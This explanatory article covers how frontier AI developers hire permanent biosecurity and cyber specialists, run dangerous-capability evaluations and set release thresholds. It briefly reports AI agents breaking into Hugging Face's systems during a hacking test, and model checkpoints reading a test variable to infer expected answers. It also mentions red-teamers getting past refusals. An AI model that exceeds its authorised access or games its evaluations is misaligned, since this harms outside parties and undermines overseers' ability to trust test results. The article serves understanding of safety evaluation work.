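# Permanent biosecurity and cyber teams inside frontier AI developers

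## How developers test models for dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking skills

Several frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the highest capability available, permanently employ biologists, chemists and offensive-security researchers (who break into computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses). These specialists assess whether a new model could help someone cause mass harm, and they help design restrictions to prevent it. Their teams include Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and OpenAI's preparedness team. The companies previously relied on short contracts for this work.

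Knowledge of these subjects is dual-use, meaning it can serve good or bad ends. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said in a September 2026 Financial Times article (republished in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*) that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into the antidote or the vaccine. A company that kept all of this information out of a model would lose much of the medical use too, so developers build the capable model and then try to find out how dangerous it is.

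### From training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on release on 3 September 2026, shows the process well, because OpenAI published something at nearly every stage.

Engineers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and specialists can test these months before customers see the model. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google checks various checkpoints for a material jump in ability after each run of post-training (the later phase, which shapes how a model behaves), and carries out a full assessment before a new model's first outside release. Based on a few days of internal tests in early August and expert assessments, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had the highest level of hacking ability on its scale.

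A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, but testers want to know what it could do if somebody got past the refusals. Companies therefore make a "helpful-only" version that rarely or never refuses. When testers use the ordinary version, they have to correct for refusals, and the correction can reverse a result. One of the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that laboratory workers seldom write down. OpenAI's warning threshold is 80%, the experts' consensus score. Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The true score lies somewhere between the two, and OpenAI used the higher figure.

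Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The rest is largely giving the model good tools, ample computing time and well-chosen instructions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to approximating what a determined attacker could extract, and to treating any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. For its hardest hacking tests, OpenAI ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subordinate copies working in parallel.

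Scores can also be too high. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI responded by building a new test set from vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended.

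The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which it has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. OpenAI distinguishes automated tests, each with a pass mark that serves as a warning line, from slower "deep dives" such as expert probing and laboratory studies. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can find that a model has crossed a threshold even when the scores are mixed. It then considers the safeguards: training the model to refuse, smaller AI systems called classifiers that screen requests and answers, and limits on who gets access. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has added reviews since the summer of 2026. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs one safety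 review to move from research to use by employees and another before public release.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. Two days before launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model had crossed the capability threshold and that the safeguards were good enough to proceed, with the most advanced hacking functions initially limited to a small group of testers.

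The last product is the system card, the public document in which a developer explains what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead. Outsiders learn these things mainly from system cards. Developers can revise the cards after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's several times in September, once to correct health scores that a faulty test set-up had distorted.

### Uplift

These judgments depend most on uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with other available means. Suppose forty volunteers with no laboratory training attempt the same harmless procedure. Of the twenty who have only the internet, five succeed (25%). Of the other twenty, who have both the internet and the model, nine succeed (45%). The uplift is 20 percentage points, or a success rate 1.8 times as high.

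This result isn't clear evidence that the model helped, because a gap at least that large in its favour would turn up by chance about one time in six even if the model gave no help at all. The comparison group's success rate matters too. If eighteen of the twenty internet users had succeeded, the task would have been too easy to show much effect from the model.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in a real laboratory, with eight participants and fairly basic procedures. The company saw no uplift from access to the model, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that unwritten laboratory know-how may be a smaller obstacle than many had supposed. That interpretation is reasonable, but eight participants are weak evidence for it.

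Anthropic's paper-based trials gave a stronger signal. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon, either with the internet alone or with a version of Claude without safeguards, and biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Making a weapon would also require obtaining materials, doing hands-on work and persisting through failure, which the trials did not test, and Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies.

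The companies do not all use the same baseline for "other available means". OpenAI's biological threshold for novices compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google compares its model with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons lets the comparison group use the best AI models of 2023. Against a fixed baseline, measured uplift will tend to grow with each model generation, even if a competitor's model already offers the same help. Google and OpenAI can consider what rival models can do later, when they decide which safeguards are enough.

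### The thresholds in force

Anthropic's current rules are version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. Commentary on the company's model documentation, including the third-party guide *CB Threat Models*, often uses CB-1 and CB-2 as shorthand for Anthropic's two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons. Google's rules date from April 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025. Google uses CBRN to mean chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The wording below is condensed.

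| Company | Level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1, known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic | CB-2, novel weapons | Substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
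| OpenAI | High, biological and chemical | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| OpenAI | Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle of a threat with no human intervention |
| OpenAI | High, cybersecurity | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |
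| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems with no human intervention, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a bare goal |
| Google | CBRN tracked level | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm |
| Google | CBRN uplift level 1 | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
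| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale |

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI treats it as High in biology and chemistry.

The cybersecurity finding was awkward for OpenAI because its 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a model at Critical until it had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. In the July breach, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused certain training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and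 restarted a large run on 28 August. Astra's system card still defines Critical almost word for word as the 2025 framework did.

Anthropic hedges more in its findings on known weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, *CB Threat Models* gives the assessment as "threshold likely crossed". In May 2026 Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold, a change meant to track the threat more closely (Anthropic, 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer wording requires that a model replace world-leading expertise. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the newer wording appears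 harder to meet.

Google's framework sets general rules and does not assess any particular Gemini model. The April version adds a tracked level, which lets Google respond to a lesser biological or chemical danger before a model reaches the main threshold.

### Why the comparison needs specialists

These thresholds are all defined by terms such as "significantly help", "meaningful" and "hardened" rather than by test scores, so somebody has to decide whether a set of scores meets them. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

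Astra's biology results show how much these tests leave to judgment. OpenAI uses four tests for the High level. On 322 virology troubleshooting questions, Astra scored 56%, against a warning line of 31% that roughly marks the 80th percentile of expert virologists. It also passed a troubleshooting test that scientists had written from their own unpublished procedures. It passed the know-how test only after the adjustment for refusals, and it failed the fourth, on errors in published protocols. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative. It decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, while allowing that laboratory studies might yet overturn this. Inferring that a model that outscores most virologists on a questionnaire would help a novice make a pathogen depends on OpenAI's hypothesis that practical laboratory skill is the main thing novices lack.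 The scores don't test that hypothesis, so judging whether it is plausible takes a biologist.

Tests for the Critical level resemble the real threat less closely, partly on purpose. For instance, OpenAI had Astra predict how mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein, and which mutations would appear in viruses that infect only bacteria. The data were unpublished, and the experiments behind them posed little danger. OpenAI admits that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult", and it set the thresholds for its three newest tests by drawing on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests now in use. OpenAI is retiring two older tests. In one of them, some checkpoints had inferred the expected number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software, which people noticed only by reading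 the transcripts.

Hacking tests are more realistic than biology tests because a developer can let the model attack a real browser or operating system. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risk, told the Financial Times that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Experts were still needed to check the result when Astra attacked a widely used browser. OpenAI's staff supervised the attack but could not offer ideas of their own. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the version people actually use, and had the model attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Somebody less familiar with browsers might have missed the difference and ended the test after 29 hours.

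Irregular, an outside security firm, tested the same model and reported that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. Whether this conflicts with a finding of Critical depends on what counts as hardened and how many systems count as "many". OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

Developers can test a model's hacking skills on a browser in a sealed environment, but biology has no equivalent test. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told the Financial Times, in the article The Irish Times carried, that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". She said that running a study that would settle whether a model can help someone build a dangerous influenza virus is often impossible or inadvisable because of the obvious biosafety concerns. Developers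 instead rely on partial evidence from questionnaires, written plans, harmless laboratory tasks and predictions about viruses that cannot hurt anyone. Experts must judge what this evidence shows as a whole, and they disagree. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the same reporters that there is no scientific consensus yet on how much risk AI poses in biology.

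## How the companies built their permanent expert teams

A developer that needs this kind of judgment can hire an outside firm for a few weeks, consult academics by the hour, or employ its own specialists. An in-house domain team is a group of domain experts whom the developer employs long term to test its models and shape its safeguards. Domain experts are people trained in biology, chemistry or offensive security rather than in machine learning.

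Contracted testers and embedded evaluators do work similar to that of the permanent teams. Contracted testers work on one model or project and then leave. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and an outside firm, Pattern Labs, ran hacking tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team research site. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access close to that of staff, but for an outside employer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in September 2026 to give independent safety teams employee-like access, according to Business Today's *AI driven drug discovery race*.

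A company's security staff may have the same training as the offensive-security researchers on a domain team, but they defend the company's own networks, code and model files against intruders. Threat-intelligence staff investigate what customers have done with a model that is already on sale. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A domain team instead tries to establish, ideally before a model's release, what a future attacker could do with it and what would stop them.

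### Anthropic's biology project

Anthropic started with outside help. Leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months in 2023 testing its model's ability to produce harmful biological information, according to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). That is roughly a month's work for one full-time employee.

Anthropic and the experts first wrote down which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how often and how accurately the model would have to supply it. Accuracy matters because causing harm usually takes many correct pieces of information in sequence, so a single alarming paragraph means little. The experts then questioned the model through a secure interface without the monitoring that covered the public product. They learned how to get past its refusals, and Anthropic developed quantitative tests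 of what the model could do.

Anthropic published only general findings and kept the details secret. The model seldom gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers in most of the areas the experts examined, but it did so more often in some. Larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with only the internet, and could let them do things they otherwise couldn't. It thought both effects were probably small but growing fast, and that the danger could become real in two or three years.

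The comparison with the internet rested largely on judgment, since Anthropic still wanted to run a measured comparison with a search engine. Anthropic published no scores, so outsiders could not check the findings. The forecast held up in a limited sense, because about two years later this risk led Anthropic to add its precautionary protections to Claude Opus 4.

The project also led to safeguards. Anthropic found that straightforward changes to training helped the model tell harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, and that classifiers made it harder to extract the long series of expert-level answers needed to build a weapon. It had added both measures to its public model by the time it published the findings.

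The project gave Anthropic reasons to want biologists as permanent staff, though it didn't explicitly argue for hiring them. It estimated that subject experts and language model specialists would together need more than 100 hours with a model to find out what it could do in one field, partly because the subject experts might have to learn how to question it. If a company recruits a new panel for every model, each panel has to learn this again. The work also has no natural end, since Anthropic wanted to repeat the comparison with a search engine on each later generation of models and finished the project with more experiments to run than it had at the start.

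Secrecy is a weaker reason for building permanent teams. The tests can contain sensitive information, so the company has to vet every new contractor. But Anthropic's remedy was to work with trusted third parties under strong information security, and it called for new, impartial organisations to test models for national-security risks.

So the project made a good case for doing this work continuously, but a less complete one for having employees do it. An outside institute on a long contract could also keep its people and test sets from one model to the next, though it would find it harder to influence how engineers train the model. Anthropic had identified possible safeguards at every step of developing and releasing a model, and trying them out requires working closely with the people who build it.

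Anthropic ended its account of the project by recruiting for a permanent team. It asked for technical researchers who could build prototypes quickly on its systems, not for biologists. The company therefore hired first for the engineering that turned expert knowledge into repeatable tests, while much of that knowledge still came from outside.

### The Frontier Red Team

The founding date of Anthropic's team is a little uncertain. In a CV he gave Congress for a December 2025 hearing, Logan Graham dates his job as head of the Frontier Red Team from November 2022, eight months before Anthropic advertised for staff, but that may be when he joined the company. In *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a reply to the British government written after the biology project, Anthropic said that a member of its technical staff, a former British official, was launching a new research team for this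 work. The description fits Graham, who advised the prime minister on AI and science policy until July 2022.

By February 2025 the team had some biologists or security specialists of its own. Heaton (2025), in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, described small groups for biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy, the last of which studies what models can do without human direction. Each group worked out how a model could cause a catastrophe in its field, designed tests for the abilities the model would need, and tried to predict when those abilities might appear. The groups also built safe demonstrations for experts and officials. Heaton wrote that the engineers who ran the tests required by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked with "internal domain leads and external domain experts". Employees were by then directing work that had depended on visiting experts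 in 2023.

The published head counts are small. The Wall Street Journal put the team at 11 people in December 2024. A year later Graham wrote in his CV that he had built and directed a team of 15 researchers and dozens of external contractors. The 15 could be the team's size then or everyone who had worked on it so far. Either way, growth of about four people in a year is modest for a company that was testing several new models a year.

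Later figures cover larger groups of staff. In March 2026 Anthropic combined the Frontier Red Team with its Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams in the new Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of advanced AI and tells the public about them. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the institute at around 30 people. If the whole red team moved there, it had fewer than 30 members, and probably far fewer, because the other two teams had staff too. In July 2026 Anthropic said that hundreds of its employees worked on safety, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* (2026). That number presumably includes engineers, alignment researchers (who study how to make models do what people intend) and analysts who review accounts, so it doesn't show how many biologists or chemists the company employs.

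The team has also moved within Anthropic. Heaton placed it inside both the policy and research organisations in 2025. Anthropic described it as a "small, focused technical research team" within Policy in a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*. The institute's head, co-founder Jack Clark, was previously Anthropic's head of policy, so moving the team there kept it under the same executive.

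The red team's focus may also be shifting. In late 2025 Anthropic described the team's research site as covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. The team's newer page, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, lists cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. "National security" could easily include biological weapons, so the new wording doesn't prove that the team gave up biology. But the 2026 advertisement also emphasized hacking and AI systems that improve themselves, and Anthropic advertised its weapons-related jobs that year under other titles. Counting only the red team would probably miss some of the company's domain experts.

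### OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI announced its team in October 2023, three months after Anthropic published its biology findings. Roth (2023) reported in The Verge that the team would track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from AI, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and models that deceive people or copy themselves. Because its work extended beyond weapons and hacking, the team needed machine-learning researchers as well as domain experts. Its first head was Aleksander Madry, a machine-learning professor at MIT.

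Madry led the team for less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI by a freelance journalist. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the team day to day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that Lilian Weng, another senior safety executive, also oversaw the work until she left the company. Around late March 2025 Candela stepped down and took what he called an internship on a team that applies AI to health care.

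OpenAI did not replace him for about ten months. In April 2025, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work on abilities, evaluations and safeguards. Decisions about risk went to the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. The position had one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A former employee wrote to the newsletter that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that they could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. This is one anonymous account, but a single team with a head could plausibly reduce the problem it describes.

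In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness to lead the technical side of its Preparedness Framework from within its Safety Systems organisation. The job involved developing threat models, running tests, setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that he had chosen Dylan Scandinaro (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Scandinaro had spent less than a year on Anthropic's technical staff. Before that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic data for the Gemini models, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*.

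Neither company chose a career biologist or professional hacker to lead its team. Graham's doctorate is in machine learning, though he once worked on a biology project at X, Google's research laboratory. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since the head has to persuade engineers and executives as well as judge evidence, but the domain expertise has to come from more junior staff or from outside the company.

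Scandinaro held the post for about six months. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its duties among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and for hacking. OpenAI denied this. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its story to say that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. He stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI systems, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

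The two accounts are more similar than the headlines made them seem. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement and had not withdrawn its story. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The accounts still differ on whether three sets of specialists under one head of safety count as a preparedness team when they no longer have a separate preparedness head.

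OpenAI still meets the definition of having an in-house domain team, because the experts remain on the payroll and still test models. But the change may matter for risks that span more than one subject, such as a model that uses hacking skills to obtain dangerous biological data. Noticing these risks would now fall to Jain, on top of her other duties.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. The biology project implied that employees have this same advantage over outsiders, so the argument has some force. It also fits an earlier management change. In July, when OpenAI's previous head of safety was leaving, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive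 would take charge of both research and safety. Experts in such a structure can probably influence a model earlier, but their manager is also responsible for getting the research done.

Hiring permanent staff evidently doesn't guarantee that a team will last. OpenAI has broken up similar groups before. In 2024 it disbanded the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and the team that studied readiness for artificial general intelligence. Adnkronos lists a third group, Mission Alignment, as dissolved in early 2026. None of the three specialized in a domain such as biosecurity or cyber, and the preparedness staff have so far survived every change of leadership.

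### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Anthropic and OpenAI are a poor guide to how other companies organise the work. The Next Web wrote that "every serious lab is racing to staff a red team", and Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) described "major AI firms" as hiring explosives experts. Both articles gave examples only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their claims may well be right, but examples from two companies don't show that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers are doing the same.

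Google DeepMind has people who do related work. Dawn Bloxwich's investigators are closer to a threat intelligence team than to a team of domain experts, but some of the people who carry out assessments under Google's safety framework presumably have the relevant training. The framework does not specify whether they are permanent employees or whether they form their own team.

Job advertisements can only partly fill the gap. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the vacancies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. They warn that a team with 20 vacancies could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement can lead to one hire, ten or none. They published counts for areas such as sales, robotics and chips but not for biosecurity, so their analysis doesn't show whether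 xAI or Google DeepMind was recruiting biosecurity experts.

*Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) described Anthropic's team as unique among AI companies in having a mandate both to evaluate models and to publicise its findings widely. It may therefore attract more attention than a team of the same size that does just as much testing.

### What the 2026 recruits were to do

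In March 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each advertised a job for someone who understood chemical weapons or related dangers. The two jobs had quite different duties, though the press often treated them as a pair.

Anthropic advertised for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives", who would work with AI safety researchers to shape how its AI systems handle sensitive information about chemicals and explosives, according to Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026). Applicants needed a background in defence against such weapons and a record of turning specialised technical knowledge into safety policies or guidelines. Anthropic also wanted them to care about preserving beneficial uses, so the job was partly to avoid blocking legitimate chemists. The work would mostly produce rules for what the model should answer, what it should refuse, and what its reviewers should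 look for.

OpenAI's job was for a researcher on biological and chemical risks in the preparedness team, who would mostly produce tests. The company wanted someone to "own the scientific validity" of its evaluations, which meant designing new tests around realistic threats and keeping old ones from becoming outdated or failing unnoticed. Both problems turned up in OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra later that year.

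The researcher would also choose the data, write the grading rules and advise on where to set thresholds. OpenAI's leaders would use the researcher's reports when deciding whether to launch a model, and some of the material would go into system cards. The researcher would therefore have considerable influence over what executives and the public learn about the model. The job was open only to "US persons" under American export-control rules, mainly citizens, permanent residents and refugees. This suggests that the work involves legally restricted technical information.

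Cyber Daily described both companies as looking for chemical weapons experts. That fits Anthropic's job better, because OpenAI advertised for "exceptional research engineers". Someone who builds good tests with the help of chemists could perhaps meet that description without being a chemist. Similarly, a job title with "biological" in it doesn't show that its holder trained as a biologist, which matters when counting domain experts.

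By July 2026 Anthropic was also recruiting enforcement analysts, including one for radiological and nuclear harms and others for chemicals and explosives, fraud and cybercrime. The Next Web reported that their job was to keep Claude from helping people build weapons, run scams or break into computer systems. Anthropic wanted people with practical expertise rather than programming ability, who could think like someone trying to get past its defences. It defended the blunt job titles as the way to reach the right people. Judging by these roles, the company had come to want specialists to help run its safeguards day to day, as well as to test models before release.

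These jobs were a small part of each company's hiring. In the sample Denain and Hutcheson took in early March, all research jobs together made up 12% of Anthropic's vacancies and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%.

### Borderline cases

It makes more sense to apply the definition to the group as a whole than to each member. A strict reading would require every member to both test models and shape safeguards. That would exclude Anthropic's policy manager for chemical weapons, an employee who has the right training but may never run a test on a model. If the policy manager decides what a classifier should block and a colleague tests whether people can get past it, together they do a domain team's work. The department's name shouldn't count for much either. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team belonged to the policy organisation while it was running experiments on the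 company's most capable models.

The enforcement analysts are harder to classify. An analyst who writes the rules for nuclear questions and tries to get around them before a launch belongs to the domain team, while one who spends the day reviewing suspicious accounts does threat intelligence, even if they know a lot of physics. Many probably do some of both, which is useful because real attempts at misuse show which dangers the tests missed.

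Anthropic doesn't keep threat intelligence fully separate from hacking tests. In June 2026 it published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) under the Frontier Red Team's name. The three had spent a year investigating how attackers used AI in real hacking operations, and they sorted the attacks using a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. The paper is threat intelligence, but its results would also be useful to anyone designing a hacking test.

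A company's biologists aren't necessarily part of a domain team, either. According to Business Today, Anthropic has opened a biology laboratory for its work in the life sciences, where researchers can check a model's predictions by experiment. Scientists there could be well-qualified permanent employees and still have no part in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Their knowledge would be very useful to the safety staff, and the company may well consult them, but occasional consultation wouldn't make them part of a domain team.

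By Graham's figures, contractors outnumbered the Frontier Red Team's own researchers. Whether a team counts as in-house seems to depend less on those numbers than on who chooses the dangers to study, who interprets the results, and who still knows how the tests work after the contractors leave. In the 2023 biology project, the specialist knowledge came largely from outside, so Anthropic had technical staff with expert advisers rather than an in-house domain team. The arrangement Heaton described in 2025 does count as an in-house team, because employees led the work in each field.

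Graham's CV doesn't give the number of biologists and security specialists, as opposed to machine-learning researchers, among the 15 researchers, so it is unclear how securely the team meets the definition. A team with one staff biologist and thirty contracted ones would no longer meet it if the staff biologist resigned. The team could still rerun its old biology tests, but nobody on staff would be qualified to interpret the scores.

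## Early access to models and faster testing

The main argument for permanent staff is that they can find problems sooner and act on them more often. A model's dangerous abilities change during training, and employees can test versions that outsiders never see. They can report their findings to the people who train the model and build its safeguards while there is still time to make changes. They can also use each round of testing to improve the next. If all of this is true, a developer with its own biologists and hackers should catch more problems before release than one that hands a finished model to consultants.

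Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and is about its own conduct, so it's better evidence of what such a team can do than of what most teams do.

### Testing an unfinished model

Anthropic tested many versions of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026, including several checkpoints with ordinary safety training, several helpful-only ones and the final candidate, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. Some checkpoints did better on the tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others did better on hacking or on working without human direction. So the last version to come out of training isn't necessarily the most dangerous in every field. Anthropic counted every checkpoint's scores in its final assessment, and many of its published results on dangerous abilities come from whichever checkpoint scored highest.

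Testing earlier checkpoints gives a company longer to prepare safeguards. It can also reveal an ability that is less obvious in the final model but that someone may be able to recover with skilful prompting. A thorough test of the final version might still be enough, since customers only get that version. The highest of several noisy scores will tend to overstate what the model can do, but this at least errs towards caution.

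A model that scores higher on tests doesn't always give people more practical help. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 across a set of biology tasks, but participants in an uplift trial scored slightly lower with the newer model and made slightly more critical errors. A company that had looked only at the tasks would have expected participants to do better with Opus 4.6.

Test results also depend on the tools that testers give a model. In one automated test of AI research skill, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) as with the standard one. A tester with time to try only the standard scaffold would have measured less than half of what the model could do on that task.

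Anthropic ran all the evaluations in the system card except those it credits to outside testers. Outsiders see fewer model versions than internal teams because developers choose to share fewer, and a developer could share more without hiring anyone.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer's biologists worry that a model could help an untrained person troubleshoot laboratory work that keeps failing.

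1. **Threat model.** The biologists write down who might cause harm, what that person lacks, and what kind of help would make a difference. In this case it's somebody with a basic science degree who can't work out why an experiment failed.
2. **Test.** They collect 40 descriptions of failed but harmless experiments, each with a diagnosis that specialists agree on. Engineers build a sealed environment to run the test in.
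3. **Surprising result.** The previous checkpoint scored 40% and the new one scores 70%. The biologists read the answers to see whether the model reasoned its way to them, remembered them from a published source, or benefited from a grading mistake.
4. **Re-elicitation.** They try the helpful-only version with better tools and more time, and the score rises to 80%. They also find that some of the cases had appeared online, and replace them. The score settles at 65%, still far above the last checkpoint.
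5. **Change.** Engineers adjust the training, or the biologists give the people who build the classifiers examples of what to block.
6. **Retest.** The biologists test the changed model on new cases, and check that it still helps with ordinary science.

According to Heaton, the groups for each field at Anthropic designed the tests in early 2025, while engineers built the sealed environments, the software for analysing results and the frameworks for getting the best performance from a model. A more formal review follows the testing. For Opus 4.6, the biology and cyber teams and a new team called Takeoff Intel wrote up their findings, a separate internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's scaling policy made the decision.

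Suppose a company has 20 days to test a model before release. A round of testing by outsiders takes 10 days, because the company has to arrange access, brief the testers and wait for their report, while a round by its own staff takes 2 days. In that time, outside testers can complete 2 rounds and staff can complete 10.

Suppose a team finds and fixes a third of the remaining problems in each round of testing. After 2 rounds, 44% of the original problems are left (2/3 × 2/3), and after 10 rounds, less than 2%. But if a fifth of the problems are of a kind that nobody on the team has thought to test for, no number of rounds will find those, and 56% of all the problems are left after 2 rounds and 21% after 10. After the first several rounds, somebody with a different idea of what to look for would be more useful than another round.

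The 2-day figure is also optimistic. Staff can rerun an automated set of questions in a day, but a trial with people takes much longer. In Anthropic's paper-based trial, participants had up to two days just to write their plans. When the company's staff had to resolve a serious biology question quickly in 2025, they took almost a week. At six days a round, a 20-day window has room for only 3 rounds, which would leave 30% of the problems even if the team had no blind spots.

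### The ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, five members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team learned at a conference in California that a controlled trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, indicated the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They studied the results for hours but could not tell whether the model was safe, and Anthropic delayed the release by 10 days. TIME reported this in a March 2026 cover article, which the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarised.

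Bloomberg Businessweek had described the decision in more detail in May 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, learned of the problem in a Slack message from senior members of the safety team, only days before the release. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. Experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, happened to be at the same conference as the staff and worked with them in the hotel room, while Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei told them that if they did, "you will not do a good job", and asked for more rigorous tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Amodei called the delay "painful".

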